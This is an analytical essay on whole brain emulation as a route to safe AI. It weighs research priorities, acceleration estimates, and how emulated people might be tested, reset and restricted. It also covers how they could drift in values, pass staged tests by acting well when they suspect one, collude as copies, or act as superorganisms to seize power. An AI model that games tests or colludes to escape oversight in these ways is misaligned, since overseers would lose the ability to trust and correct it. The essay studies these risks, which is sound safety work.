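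Byrnes thinks the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms, which are the main source of human intelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits for innate drives. Some of these circuits make eating pleasant when we are hungry, and others underlie loneliness and compassion. If developers worked out the cortex first, they could build a very capable learner without knowing how to make it care about anyone. He therefore hopes that scientists will understand the drives first, and the learning algorithms much later.

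Byrnes thinks research is currently going the other way, because nearly all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the brain's learning regions. They ask how a reward changes what the brain has learned, while he wants to know how the brain decides what counts as a reward.

A connectome would help much more with his question than with understanding the cortex. In the cortex, it would mainly record the results of learning, much as a language model's parameters record the results of training but not the training procedure. Scientists have also studied the cortex heavily. It repeats similar circuits throughout, so small experiments can reveal much of what a larger map would show, and the MICrONS project has already mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

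The hypothalamus and brainstem are harder to study piecemeal. Byrnes estimates that they contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job, and that specialists carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate the work would take centuries. A map would show which groups were worth studying first, especially if it also recorded the signalling molecules that neurons use. Researchers would still need theories and further experiments to work out, for example, which circuit produces compassion. They would also need human tissue, because human social drives may differ from those of other animals, including chimpanzees.

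Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. Developers currently train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which may improve outward behaviour while leaving any hidden goals intact. Maps of the deep-brain circuits for reward and social behaviour could suggest better training signals. Byrnes says he had some part in bringing the essay about, so it is not wholly independent support for his view.

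No one has yet turned a circuit from the hypothalamus into a method for aligning AI. Understanding these circuits would most clearly help if AGI learned from rewards as Byrnes thinks people do, because its makers would then have to choose what it found rewarding. It is less clear how much this would help with a language model. His estimate of the danger also depends on his theory of the brain, which he presents as his opinion and not a consensus.

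### Where Byrnes and the 2026 author disagree

Byrnes also doubts that developers could use a brain model they did not understand. He says that simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor is so inefficient that the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 game *Pong* that way in real time, but someone who understands the game can write a version that runs on almost any computer. He thinks developers would likewise need to understand the brain's learning algorithm, and that they would not learn much about it from a connectome.

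The 2026 author grants that mapping connections alone would not produce an emulation and may be safer than other routes. But publishing a connectome could make partial emulations easier, particularly if the human cortex differs from the mouse cortex in useful ways. An emulation project would want a map of the whole brain, including the cortex. Byrnes's strongest case is for mapping the deep regions, which a laboratory could do without mapping the rest.

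Their larger disagreement is over how much delay to give up for progress on alignment. Byrnes accepts that even his ideal connectome project might bring AGI forward, but he thinks the risk is low enough to be worth taking because the project would probably teach researchers something important about alignment. The author opposes almost anything that makes the brain's algorithms noticeably easier to discover. As an example, the author suggested that shortening a 30-year pause to 28 years would not be worth an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within a decade, but warned that the example might misrepresent Byrnes's position.

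The author also thinks alignment research has little chance of succeeding soon. To know what an AI will ultimately do, researchers must understand how its values survive as it learns and changes itself. The author thinks they cannot do that without learning how intelligence works, which is the dangerous knowledge they are trying to avoid. Byrnes also expects alignment research to fail, but he sees no better plan. He thinks it is extremely unlikely that all the relevant basic research could be stopped everywhere. The author thinks treaties and professional disapproval could delay AGI considerably, though not forever.

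They also disagree about how to judge safety researchers' promises. Many people have said they would speed up AI a little to make it much safer, and both men think the results were bad. The author concludes that funders cannot reliably tell good proposals from bad ones and should usually refuse them. Byrnes thinks funders should be sceptical but still examine each argument. He pointed out that the author had co-written a theoretical paper that would fail this test. The paper was on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. The author agreed and said it probably should not have been published.

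Finally, the author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, while Byrnes puts the chance of that below half. Byrnes thinks a connectome could also be useful if AGI came later. A basic human one might be ready in 2040 or 2050, and scientists would then need years to interpret it, so he wants to start now. Someone could accept everything Byrnes says about the hypothalamus and still side with the author, if they thought a long delay was possible and alignment research was hopeless without one.

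### Eth's case for nanoscale probes

Eth is more hopeful about emulation research, provided that it favours emulation over neuromorphic AI. He graphed how safe he expected different kinds of AGI to be against their similarity to a human brain, and the curve was J-shaped. He expected safety to fall at first, because more brain-like systems are messier and harder to align, and then to rise steeply very close to a real human brain, where systems start to inherit human values. De novo AGI is at the left end of the curve, neuromorphic AI near the bottom and emulation at the top right.

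No measurements support the curve, and its height at each end is a judgement. Its shape is still useful for thinking about research that stops partway, because a programme that makes ordinary AI more brain-like may make it less safe for a long time before making it safer. The 2026 argument is similar, but it describes how the value of a research programme changes as the programme progresses, while Eth compares finished systems.

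Eth proposed developing nanoscale neural probes that would record activity inside and between cells throughout a living brain. He argued that emulation almost certainly needs them, because much of the brain's computation happens within cells and synapses, and electron microscopes can only show the structure of dead tissue. Neuromorphic AI could probably do without them, since its builders need only some general principles and can design the rest themselves. Better probes would therefore remove an obstacle to emulation that neuromorphic AI doesn't face. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scans of preserved brains, combined with experiments on neurons in dishes, might be enough. If they were right, emulation needs the probes less, which weakens the case for developing them.

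One objection is that probes would also help neuromorphic AI, and Eth admitted that they would favour it over de novo AGI. He replied that neuromorphic AI and emulation depend on much of the same science, so they might become possible within a few years of each other, while de novo AGI depends on different research and might arrive much earlier or later. A technology that brought emulation forward by a few years relative to neuromorphic AI could therefore change which of those two came first. Bringing neuromorphic AI forward by a few years relative to de novo AGI would be less likely to change their order.

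Probes could make emulation arrive first only if de novo AGI is slow to arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that without probes neuromorphic AI would arrive in 2070, emulation in 2073 and de novo AGI in 2100. If probes brought neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by eight, emulation would come first, in 2065. But if de novo AGI arrives in 2035, it comes first with or without the probes. Recent forecasts look much more like the second case.

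Probes would also show how living synapses change as an animal learns. A connectome cannot, which is a large part of why Byrnes considers connectomes safe. Probes could therefore give AI developers the information he hopes they will not get for a long time. Eth mentions other benefits, including brain–computer interfaces that might make people more capable or let AI act as an extension of a person. A commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* also expects such interfaces long before emulation and thinks they might help with alignment.

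He preferred speeding up probes and AI safety research to slowing anything down. Far fewer people work on them than on neuroscience or AI, so each additional person makes a bigger difference, and a campaign against whole fields might drive out the most careful researchers. The 2026 author would reply that probes are not purely a safety technology, since anyone could use them.

### How much sooner AGI might arrive

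These arguments give little indication of how large the effect is. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the memo arguing that emulation is unlikely to arrive in time to matter, estimates that a $100 million investment in emulation research would bring AGI forward by less than a day.

The calculation first asks how much of AI progress comes from neuroscience. A generous count of the major advances in deep learning gives neuroscience about 20% of the credit over the whole history of the field, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. Spending suggests 2% or less, with $2–4 billion a year going to the relevant neuroscience and $100–200 billion to AI research and development. The memo settles on an average of 3%, while calling zero the most likely value. It then estimates that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience:

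0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Investment's share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| Acceleration | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

By the memo's reasoning, a single $100 million investment brings AGI forward by 0.8 days in total, though the label "per year of AI timeline" could suggest 0.8 days for every year until AGI. If AGI is further away, neuroscience contributes to more years of AI progress, but the $100 million is a smaller share of all the neuroscience done by then, and the two effects cancel. The per-year reading would be right if someone spent $100 million every year.

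These estimates are rough, like the memo's others, and the spending figures vary. The 7% figure is based on $1–2 billion a year of relevant neuroscience, but the comparison with AI spending uses $2–4 billion, and another passage gives about $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. With the other inputs unchanged, that range of spending would give between a quarter of a day and about two days, so the uncertainty makes little difference to the conclusion.

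A larger uncertainty is whether neuroscience contributes steadily or through rare breakthroughs. AI may be missing one fundamental idea that is easiest to find by studying the brain. In one scenario in the memo, each decade has a 20% chance of producing such a discovery, which would bring AGI forward by five years. The expected speedup is then one year per decade, or 10%, which is the table's high value for neuroscience's share.

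A $100 million investment would almost certainly not bring AGI forward at all, but there is a small chance that it would do so by years. At $1.5 billion a year, relevant neuroscience would cost $15 billion over a decade, so the investment would pay for about one part in 150. If every dollar were equally likely to lead to the discovery, the investment would have about a 1 in 750 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years, which averages out at two or three days. Emulation research may be more likely than other neuroscience to find the missing idea, because it sets out to reproduce whatever makes brains intelligent. If it were ten times as likely per dollar, the chance would be about 1 in 75 and the average about 24 days.

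The success of language models is evidence against a missing idea. Their developers improved them through more data, better training methods and larger computers, with little help from recent neuroscience. Older connections between AI and neuroscience are also weaker than they look. In temporal-difference learning, a famous example of AI resembling the brain, a system learns from the gap between successive predictions. Sutton developed it from psychology and mathematics nearly a decade before Schultz's 1997 work on dopamine found a similar signal in the brain. Gershman (2024) argues that in most of the standard examples, ideas went from AI to neuroscience. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the coming progress in mapping and modelling brains, so AI's influence on neuroscience may continue.

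The 2026 post does not dispute this history, but attributes it to how little neuroscientists yet understand. If so, we can learn little from the past about a project that came close to a working emulation. Such a project would have put most of what makes people intelligent on a computer, and its effect on AI could be far greater than its share of neuroscience spending suggests. The memo estimates the average effect of a modest investment, most of which would lead nowhere, while the 2026 post is about research that makes serious progress. Both could be right. The next $100 million might do almost no harm, while a programme costing tens of billions might become dangerous as it neared success.

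The memo's estimate of 0.8 days also assumes that AI companies continue to spend heavily on their own research. Under a long moratorium, they would contribute much less to progress, and neuroscience might contribute most of what remained, so each discovery about how brains learn would matter more. The estimate is therefore least reliable in the situation where emulation research looks most useful, since a moratorium would give emulation its best chance of arriving before AGI.

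### Sorting one project from another

Emulation projects carry very different risks, so a funder would do better to judge them separately. The most important considerations are what a project would reveal, who could use the results, and whether AGI developers would need them.

Byrnes's distinction between learning algorithms and drives shows why the last of these matters. If developers need a discovery to build AGI, publishing it early could speed them up. Alignment researchers would gain little extra time to work with it, because someone would have had to make the discovery before AGI anyway. If developers can build AGI without the discovery, publishing it does less harm, but the work may not happen unless someone funds it for the sake of safety. The table applies these tests to the main kinds of project, and its entries are judgements based on the arguments above.

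| Project | What it would reveal | Who could use it | Would AGI need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the hypothalamus and brainstem | Circuits behind innate drives | Mostly alignment researchers and doctors | Probably not |
| Map of the human cortex | What one brain has learned, with some clues to how | Anyone, once published | Probably not, though it might help |
| Experiments on lasting changes in synapses | Rules by which neurons learn | AI developers as well as emulation researchers | Perhaps, if AGI has to learn as brains do |
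| Nanoscale probes | Activity and learning in living brains | Anyone able to buy them | Probably not, but they would help neuromorphic AI |
| Brain models completed with machine learning | Ways to turn partial emulations into capable AI | AI developers, almost immediately | Not if language models are enough |

The map of the deep regions does best on all three tests. A laboratory could publish it without mapping the cortex, and it would be useful even if nobody attempted an emulation. Faster microscopes are harder to judge, because the same instrument could map the deep regions or the cortex. Funders could require a laboratory to start with the hypothalamus, and could keep any cortex data private. Keeping one set of images private would be easier than keeping an entire emulation programme secret, but other laboratories could still build the microscopes.

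Experiments on how synapses change are the hardest case. A useful emulation depends on them, but they might also give AI developers a learning algorithm years before anyone scanned a person. A small study of one type of synapse would add little to the thousands of papers already published. A programme of a hundred million measurements to find the rules for every type of neuron would carry much more of the risk described in the 2026 post. Keeping its results private would require the kind of secrecy that the post's author doubts anyone can maintain.

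## Judging whether an emulated person can be trusted with power

Nobody knows how to write down human values in a form that a machine would interpret as people do. Eth gives fairness and happiness as examples, and calls the task of specifying them "Herculean". Emulation seems to avoid this task. If a team faithfully copied a decent person, the copy would care about fairness because the original did, and nobody would have to define the word. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true emulation would be, in a sense, an aligned or mostly aligned AGI.

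The argument assumes that the copy is accurate and stays accurate, and that the original person deserved to be trusted with so much power. Any of these assumptions could be false, and each calls for different precautions.

### Errors that act like a drug or an illness

The effects of benzodiazepines and of small genetic differences suggest that slight errors in an emulation's learning rules, which govern lasting changes in synapses, could alter the emulated person's character. SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, also change how people process emotions. People affected in these ways can still talk, reason and recognise their friends. An emulated person with such errors might be in a similar condition permanently, and doctors would have no experience of such cases.

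Most models of learning could not represent these effects even in principle. In a living brain, long-term memory depends on chains of enzymes, on which genes are active and on the production of new proteins. Hormones, stress and sleep all act through these processes. The usual models leave them out and fit a curve to the results of laboratory stimulation, so they have no inputs for hormones, stress or sleep.

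Eth is less worried about small mistakes, because brains tolerate small disturbances and an engineered AI might not. This argument is good for fast signalling, but evidence from drugs suggests that mood, memory and judgement are more delicate. Testers might therefore find an emulation articulate, with the right memories and sense of humour, and miss an error in what it was gradually learning to fear or want. A worse error would be easier to deal with, because nobody would give power to an emulation that seemed drunk or psychotic.

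Short tests are likely to miss errors that accumulate. Suppose a faulty rule makes an emulated person's suspicion of others grow by 1% a day. After a week the person would be 7% more suspicious, which friends would attribute to a strange experience. After six months, the person would be six times as suspicious as at the start. A real brain has processes that counteract such runaway changes, but modellers might get those wrong too. If the team had filled gaps in the model with machine learning, the divergence could begin within a minute.

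A longer test would help, but testers would have nothing exact to compare the results with. The scan destroys the original brain, and even two perfect copies would become different as they had different experiences. Testers would have to decide whether the original might have changed in the same way anyway. Relatives could help, though they would also expect someone who had just become software to be upset. Experiments on mice could show whether an emulated animal still forms memories normally, but not whether an emulated person would still keep a promise. Even an emulation running at five times human speed would need over ten weeks to experience a year of testing.

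### Changes after the copy starts running

An accurate copy could still become a different person, particularly if its owners tried to improve it. Shulman writes that they could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive.

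This would be artificial selection, and it could work without anyone understanding why a change helped. It is uncertain how well it would work. Random changes to something as complicated as a brain are usually harmful, so progress might be slow. But brains can survive drastic changes. Some people live fairly normal lives after surgeons remove an entire hemisphere.

Selection of this kind would risk value drift because the experimenters would be measuring ability, and compassion could change without affecting the score. Suppose each round randomly raises or lowers a copy's compassion by a tenth of the standard deviation among people. After 100 rounds, the typical change would be one standard deviation, which is noticeable but not extreme. Suppose instead that slightly colder copies do better on the tests, so that every round lowers compassion by a twentieth of a standard deviation. After 100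 rounds, compassion would have fallen by five standard deviations, to a level found in about one person in 3.5 million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a small, steady bias in what a test rewards can matter more than larger random changes.

Competition would make such a bias more likely. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), which Salamon cites, describes a world in which engineers can separate job skills from the human traits that normally come with them. Shulman adds that owners might have to adopt a profitable alteration even if it raised an emulation's risk of insanity or changed its values, because rivals who used it would otherwise drive them out of business.

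Eth replies that emulated people would presumably not want to become the kind of agents they disapprove of. They could leave long gaps between rounds of improvement, so that each generation had time to find safer ways of making the next change. They could also stop once they were somewhat more capable than humans, and use that ability for AI safety research. Eth expects improvement to be slow anyway because the brain is messy, which would give people time to stop an emulation that was becoming dangerous.

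This is a reasonable prediction about a careful person acting alone, but caution would work only if everyone were careful. One owner who skipped the pauses could overtake the rest, which is an argument for strict regulation or for leaving the technology to a single organisation. Another problem is that repeated random alteration produces many psychologically broken copies, so the emulated people willing to try it on themselves would tend to be those who were not horrified by this.

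Even a careful group might fail to notice the drift, because each generation would judge the next by values that had already shifted a little. A stored copy of the original person would be a steadier judge. *AGI and Lock-in*, an essay on the research group Forethought's website, raises the related possibility that people could preserve whole minds and ask their opinion of later choices. An emulated person could wake an early version of themselves before each alteration and ask for its approval. But if the later version had become much more capable, the early one might be unable to tell whether its successor had gained understanding or lost some of its original values.

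An emulated person's values could also drift without anyone editing them. At five times human speed, they would live through a century in twenty calendar years, perhaps with little company. Almost no one has ever lived that long, and nobody knows how such a life would affect a human mind.

### Choosing the person, and giving them power

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that even if the copy is accurate and nobody alters it, the emulated person's position is a large risk, because that person would be both very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. The paper still considers the risk worth taking.

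A person's record of decent behavior comes from living among rough equals, where laws apply, colleagues can object and wrongdoers can be imprisoned. That record is weak evidence of how the same person would behave as an emulation that can copy itself, think faster than any opponent and never die. A faithful emulation would do whatever the original would have done in that position, but no one has ever been in it, so even the original could only guess. Human brains are also capable of cruelty, and a faithful emulation would have that capacity too.

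Eth doubts that the arrival of emulation would lead to an immediate takeover, because the world already contains billions of minds with human-level intelligence and none of them has taken it over. This is reassuring about one emulated person running at about human speed, but much less so about thousands of copies of the same ambitious person working together.

Eth also thinks the first emulated people would probably be more ethical than average. More people would want to upload someone much better than themselves than someone much worse, especially with so much at stake, and there would probably be a public debate about whom to choose. He admits that unethical people might have the means to get themselves uploaded.

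The public could have that debate only if it knew about the project and had some say in it. Each early emulation would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, so in practice whoever controlled a large computing centre would choose whom to emulate. A company's directors might sincerely look for the most ethical candidate but still choose someone who shared their opinions.

As emulation became cheaper, employers would have more say in who is emulated. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a world where emulated people do almost all the work and businesses copy whoever is most profitable. Eth accepts that market forces in such a world would probably outweigh any early preference for ethical people. Hanson sees weak evidence that most emulated workers would be more law-abiding and trustworthy than people today. But employers want workers they can trust to follow instructions,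 and such workers could still help an employer do harm.

Shulman notes that a state could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one suitable person, and use them either to defend a liberal constitution or to enforce a permanent dictatorship. The copies would be equally loyal in both cases, so when a government calls an emulated official trustworthy, people outside that government should ask whose orders the official was chosen to follow.

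The scanning method would also limit the choice of candidates. As long as scanning destroys the brain, living volunteers will have to accept death, at least temporarily, for an uncertain chance of waking up. Those who agree are likely to be unusually willing to take risks, which may make them less suited to supervising dangerous technology. Projects could instead use brains preserved after death, but they would have to choose among people who had arranged for preservation, and they could not interview them first.

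### Testing, restoring and restricting copies

The first safeguard would be ordinary psychological screening. Eth considers this a major advantage of emulation, because psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to recognise antisocial tendencies in people, while no comparable profession exists for de novo AI. Screening could start years before the scan, with the candidate's history and the opinions of people who know them well.

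After the scan, testers could do much more. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software while the copy decides what to do. A human official who has seen through one fake bribe will expect another, but testers could restart an emulated official from the same saved file before each offer, so that every offer seemed to be the first.

Testers could estimate how often the person gives in. If 3,000 copies each faced a staged bribe and all refused, testers could be about 95% confident that the true acceptance rate was below one in a thousand. They would have to vary the details, because identical copies in identical situations might make the same choice 3,000 times. If each test took one day of the copy's time, a single machine running at five times human speed would take 600 days. The result would also apply only to that sort of bribe,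 and only if the copies believed the offer was real. Anyone who volunteers for emulation will have heard about staged tests and could behave well whenever they suspect one.

To prevent drift, operators could regularly restore each copy to a saved version that had passed its tests. In Shulman's proposal, the copies agree to this in advance. Restoring also erases whatever the copies have learned since that version was saved, so a supervisor restored every morning could still check a document but wouldn't notice that a colleague had been behaving oddly for months. Operators could let some copies run longer for that kind of work and accept more drift.

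Operators could also restrict what each copy does. Salamon compares the idea to a panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate, and calls it "sort of a dystopic vision". She argues that an organisation can be more predictable than its members if each has a narrow, carefully tested role. Shulman describes inspectors who can send only short, public messages, which makes it hard to pass on secrets in code. Each inspector also has a separate way to report colleagues who break the rules.

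Using several inspectors helps only if they fail independently. Suppose each has a 10% chance of overlooking a certain kind of fraud. If five unrelated people check the same work, the chance that all of them miss it is one in 100,000. If the five are recent copies of one person, they may all have the same blind spot, and the chance could be close to 10%. Copies are also likely to sympathise with one another. Emulating people from different cultures, as Eth suggests, would therefore improve the checking as well as represent more points of view, though each additional person would need another scan and another set of tests.

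### The objection that these are done to a person

Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might prevent such a system. Bradley and Saad (2025) develop the objection in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, arguing that if an AI system may have interests of its own, aligning it could easily wrong it in many ways, so there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems. They do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible or recommend releasing unaligned systems.

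Their main example is Emma, a fictional emulation built around 2080 by a non-profit company called OpenMind. The company combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers into one model, which at first has no coherent thoughts. After several million years of simulated brain activity, Emma's mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis, and after about a million more she can think clearly. OpenMind then tests her in virtual worlds, sometimes letting her believe she has escaped. When the company dislikes a choice she makes, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. This stage takes about ten million years of her time and just under two years in the outside world. Groups of her copies then go through another ten billion years of tests before the company puts her on general sale, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

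Bradley and Saad identify ten kinds of wrong in this story. The table shows how safety measures cause some of them, with a possible remedy for each and their objection to it.

| Safety measure | Wrong | Possible remedy | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting failed or outdated copies | Destroying a person | Keep backups | This creates still more people, whom someone must protect indefinitely |
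| Staged situations | Deception | Ask for informed consent | A person who knows the truth cannot be deceived as the test requires |
| Monitoring thoughts | Surveillance | Ask for consent later | Earlier manipulation may have produced the consent |
| Altering the brain after bad choices | Brainwashing | Make the person glad of the result | The person had no say in the changes that produced the gladness |
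| Closed environments and limits on ability | Confinement and stunting | Allow more freedom inside, or more growth later | An innocent prisoner is still wronged, and later growth may be unsafe |

They add that OpenMind wrongs Emma by creating her for its own purposes, making her suffer, exploiting her labour and denying her any political voice. There might also be harms that no biological person could experience or imagine, and the company would have to rule those out too.

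OpenMind might claim self-defence, since an unaligned Emma could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that the company destroyed many early versions before they could threaten anyone, and that it created the danger itself. OpenMind might also give Emma enough pleasure to make her life worth living overall, but Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to punch her. A pleasant life for later copies also could not make up for what happened to earlier ones. Finally, OpenMind might argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise win the race, but if every company reasoned that way, they would create the race they feared.

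These objections apply even if we are unsure whether Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to assign at least a 50% chance that she is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary person's. They argue that even at 1%, the number of copies and the length of their lives make the expected harm enormous.

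But unlike the emulations that safety advocates have in mind, Emma is a blend of thousands of people and has no character until OpenMind trains one into her. She therefore lacks the main advantage of emulation, which is that a known person's values come with the copy. A faithful copy of one adult would not need millions of years of confusion or a new set of goals. The person being copied could also read about the tests, the monitoring and the resets before agreeing to them. These differences answer much of the complaint about brainwashing and some of the complaint about consent.

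The original person's consent only partly answers the objection to deleting copies, because the copies might later change their minds. Bradley and Saad stress that consent at one time does not guarantee consent at another. Whether a copy would still consent depends heavily on what it thinks deletion is. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard a reset as no worse than forgetting an evening. A project could choose only people who think this way, but it would be selecting for a rare attitude to death in people it wanted to have ordinary human values.

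A project that let copies change their minds would have to stop some tests early and keep running some copies it would rather delete, so it would know less about the person it was trusting. A project that ignored a copy's refusal would give a human being good reason to hate its operators and hide that hatred. Bradley and Saad suggest delaying these systems until there are answers, preferably through a global moratorium. Otherwise, governments could ban certain designs, fund research on consciousness, give AI systems legal protection, or tax them based on both how likely they are to have interests and how badly people treat them.

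### An emulated person compared with a trained AI system

An emulated person's motives are easier to know than a trained AI system's, provided the copy is accurate. Friends and colleagues may have watched the original for decades, and everyone has some experience of how ambition, guilt and affection influence people. Developers of a trained AI system have to infer its motives from its behaviour and internal activity. But they can choose its training, while an emulation project has to accept the whole person, including any loyalties and resentments that the screening missed.

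At present, a language model would be easier to inspect than an emulated brain. Both are software, so researchers could read every value in either, but they have years of practice studying language models and can retrain a model or change its design to make it easier to study. The connections in an emulated brain would also keep changing as the person learned. Neuroscience would help researchers find the regions involved in fear or reward, but recognising fear is much easier than detecting a plan to deceive someone.

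**Amount of testing.** The trained system also does better here, because the chips needed for one emulated person could run a thousand or more copies of a current language model. Developers can therefore run far more tests, and they have been testing every generation of models. Testing people also raises stronger moral objections, though Bradley and Saad argue that AI systems may soon deserve moral consideration too, and that the less they resemble people, the harder it will be to know what harms them. Neither kind of test can establish what a capable mind will do once it knows the test is over.

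**Behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.** Almost everything about daily life would be unfamiliar to an emulated person, including having copies, lacking a biological body and knowing that an operator could erase their past week by restoring an earlier version of them. Developers can train an AI system under the conditions in which it will work, and it has no earlier life to miss. But when it fails in new conditions, people may find the failure harder to predict or recognise than a human one such as panic or vanity. An emulation project could reduce its uncertainty about a person by increasing their authority in stages, each long enough for slowly developing errors to appear. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, a probation that lasted ten years for the emulated person would take two calendar years.

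## Assessing the dangers of a world with emulations but no AGI

Emulated people could cause a catastrophe even if each of them had passed every test of character. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Shulman draws on Bostrom to describe two ways emulation could lead to such an outcome. Emulated people with objectionable values might take over the world, or, without any takeover, unrestrained competition might gradually eliminate happiness, humour and even conscious experience because they did not help anyone compete. Reducing one danger can increase the other, since a government strong enough to stop the competition could also become a permanent dictatorship.

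The size of the risk depends on how many emulated people could exist soon after the first one, how many separate groups would control them, and how well those groups could protect their computers. Even without AGI, this world would presumably have AI systems at least as good as today's.

### How suddenly emulated people could arrive

A hardware overhang would make the arrival abrupt. As an invented example, say that a computer able to run one emulated person costs $1 billion today, and that scientists need ten more years to make emulation work. If the price of computing halves every two years, it halves five times while they are working:

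$1 billion ÷ 2⁵ ≈ $31 million

The first emulation therefore needs only $31 million of hardware, and a government with $30 billion to spend could start almost a thousand at once. If the science had been ready all along, the richest project would have started one emulation as soon as it had $1 billion. The same budget would have paid for two after two years and four after four years, so people would have had a decade to get used to emulations before the price fell to $31 million.

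The starting price in this example is close to current estimates. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each emulated person would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, which would cost $0.3–1.2 billion at an assumed $30,000 a chip. The world's stock of roughly 40 million such chips could run 1,000 to 4,000 emulated people at normal speed. An operator who always used fresh copies could keep them working 8,760 hours a year, over four times a normal working year. They would then do the work of roughly 4,000 to 18,000 full-time employees, about as many as a large company has. If the stock of computing grew 32-fold before the science was ready, the equivalent workforce would be closer to that of a large city.

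Sandberg tried to estimate the overhang using the same simulation that produced his forecast dates. He counted how many emulated people $1 million could run when emulation first became possible, because an emulation would begin to compete economically with biological workers at about that price. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, $1 million bought at most one emulation, and sometimes only a thousandth of one. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the overhang was usually less than a factor of 1,000, but the most extreme quarter of results reached several billion. Those cases arose when the brain was unexpectedly simple and computers had been improving for a long time. Sandberg did not know how plausible they were.

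Sandberg's results also depended on how he projected computer prices. With an older set of price data, neuroscience came last in 51% of runs instead of 35%. With a simple exponential trend, hardware usually came last and the overhang was mild. Electricity could also slow emulation down, since most of his simulated emulations used much more power than a biological brain, and a few needed more than the whole world generates. But hardware now looks unlikely to come last, so a sudden arrival is more likely than his main results suggested.

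If scanning were the last technology needed for emulation to be developed, it would cause a different problem. Sandberg noted that people might then make many emulations from very few brains, since copying an emulation would be much faster than scanning another brain. For a while, the entire emulated population could be copies of a few people.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Much of that advantage is gone because companies have already built large stocks of fast chips for AI. They also suggested, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population would then be larger. With many scans in storage, the first emulated people could include many different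 individuals. However, this plan leaves neuroscience until last, the order most likely to produce a sudden breakthrough and a large overhang. It would protect against domination by one person's copies but give everyone less warning.

Growth after the first emulation would depend on how quickly factories could make more computers. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, suggested that an economy able to manufacture its own workers could double every month or week, compared with about every 15 years today. Going from 1,000 emulated people to a billion takes 20 doublings, or 20 months if the stock of suitable computers doubled monthly and 20 years if it doubled yearly. Early emulations would depend on existing chip factories, which take years to build, so growth would probably start closer to the yearly rate.

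The slower rate would give governments time to react, but Hanson's might not. In an exchange on Econlib, he says the whole age of emulations would last a year or two of calendar time, and the economist Bryan Caplan argues that biological humans would probably not survive the first year. Few legislatures could draft, pass and enforce a new law in that time.

### How copies of one person could act as a unit

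In his January 2010 Oxford seminar talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) argued that evolutionary pressure would favour "superorganisms" among any intelligent programs that people could copy cheaply. His paper of the same year applies the idea to emulations, defining a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, as worker ants do for their colony.

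People might accept deletion for several reasons. Some think they would survive as long as a similar copy did. Others care about a cause more than their own survival. Shulman points out that a soldier willing to die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make them unselfish. If she creates two copies and cares equally about both, she will want each to care as much about the other as about itself.

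Unlike other groups, a superorganism whose members accept deletion could use a fresh copy of a worker at her most alert for each short job, then delete it. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The superorganism could also spend heavily on training better workers without losing the investment to piracy, because its members would not make copies that harmed the group. Ordinary owners would need courts and police to prevent unlicensed copying, and the temptation would be much greater than with today's software, because copied workers could replace most of a company's staff.

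In an open market, these advantages might spread quickly. Once competition had pushed emulated workers' pay down to the cost of running them, a slightly more productive group could outbid the others for computers. Emulations that refused deletion could then no longer afford to keep running. A country could ban superorganisms, but it might fall behind one that allowed them. Shulman expects countries with bans either to abandon them or to lose influence, perhaps by force.

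Superorganisms would also avoid many of the failures that limit human conspiracies and governments. Officials take bribes, soldiers desert and plotters inform on one another. A dictator depends on police officers who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but copies of one loyal officer would be much less likely to refuse. Shulman imagines a state with one such copy for each of its other residents. That could not happen early on, because policing a city of a million people this way would take 10–40 billion H100 chips, or 250 to 1,000 times the current world stock. A group trying to seize power might need far fewer copies, though, if the copies worked as programmers, military planners and advisers.

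Shulman's most alarming example is a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's people. Self-interested citizens would regard a 90% chance of death as a disaster. For a superorganism, those deaths would be much like its everyday deletions, and it could rebuild its numbers with hardware made from the spoils.

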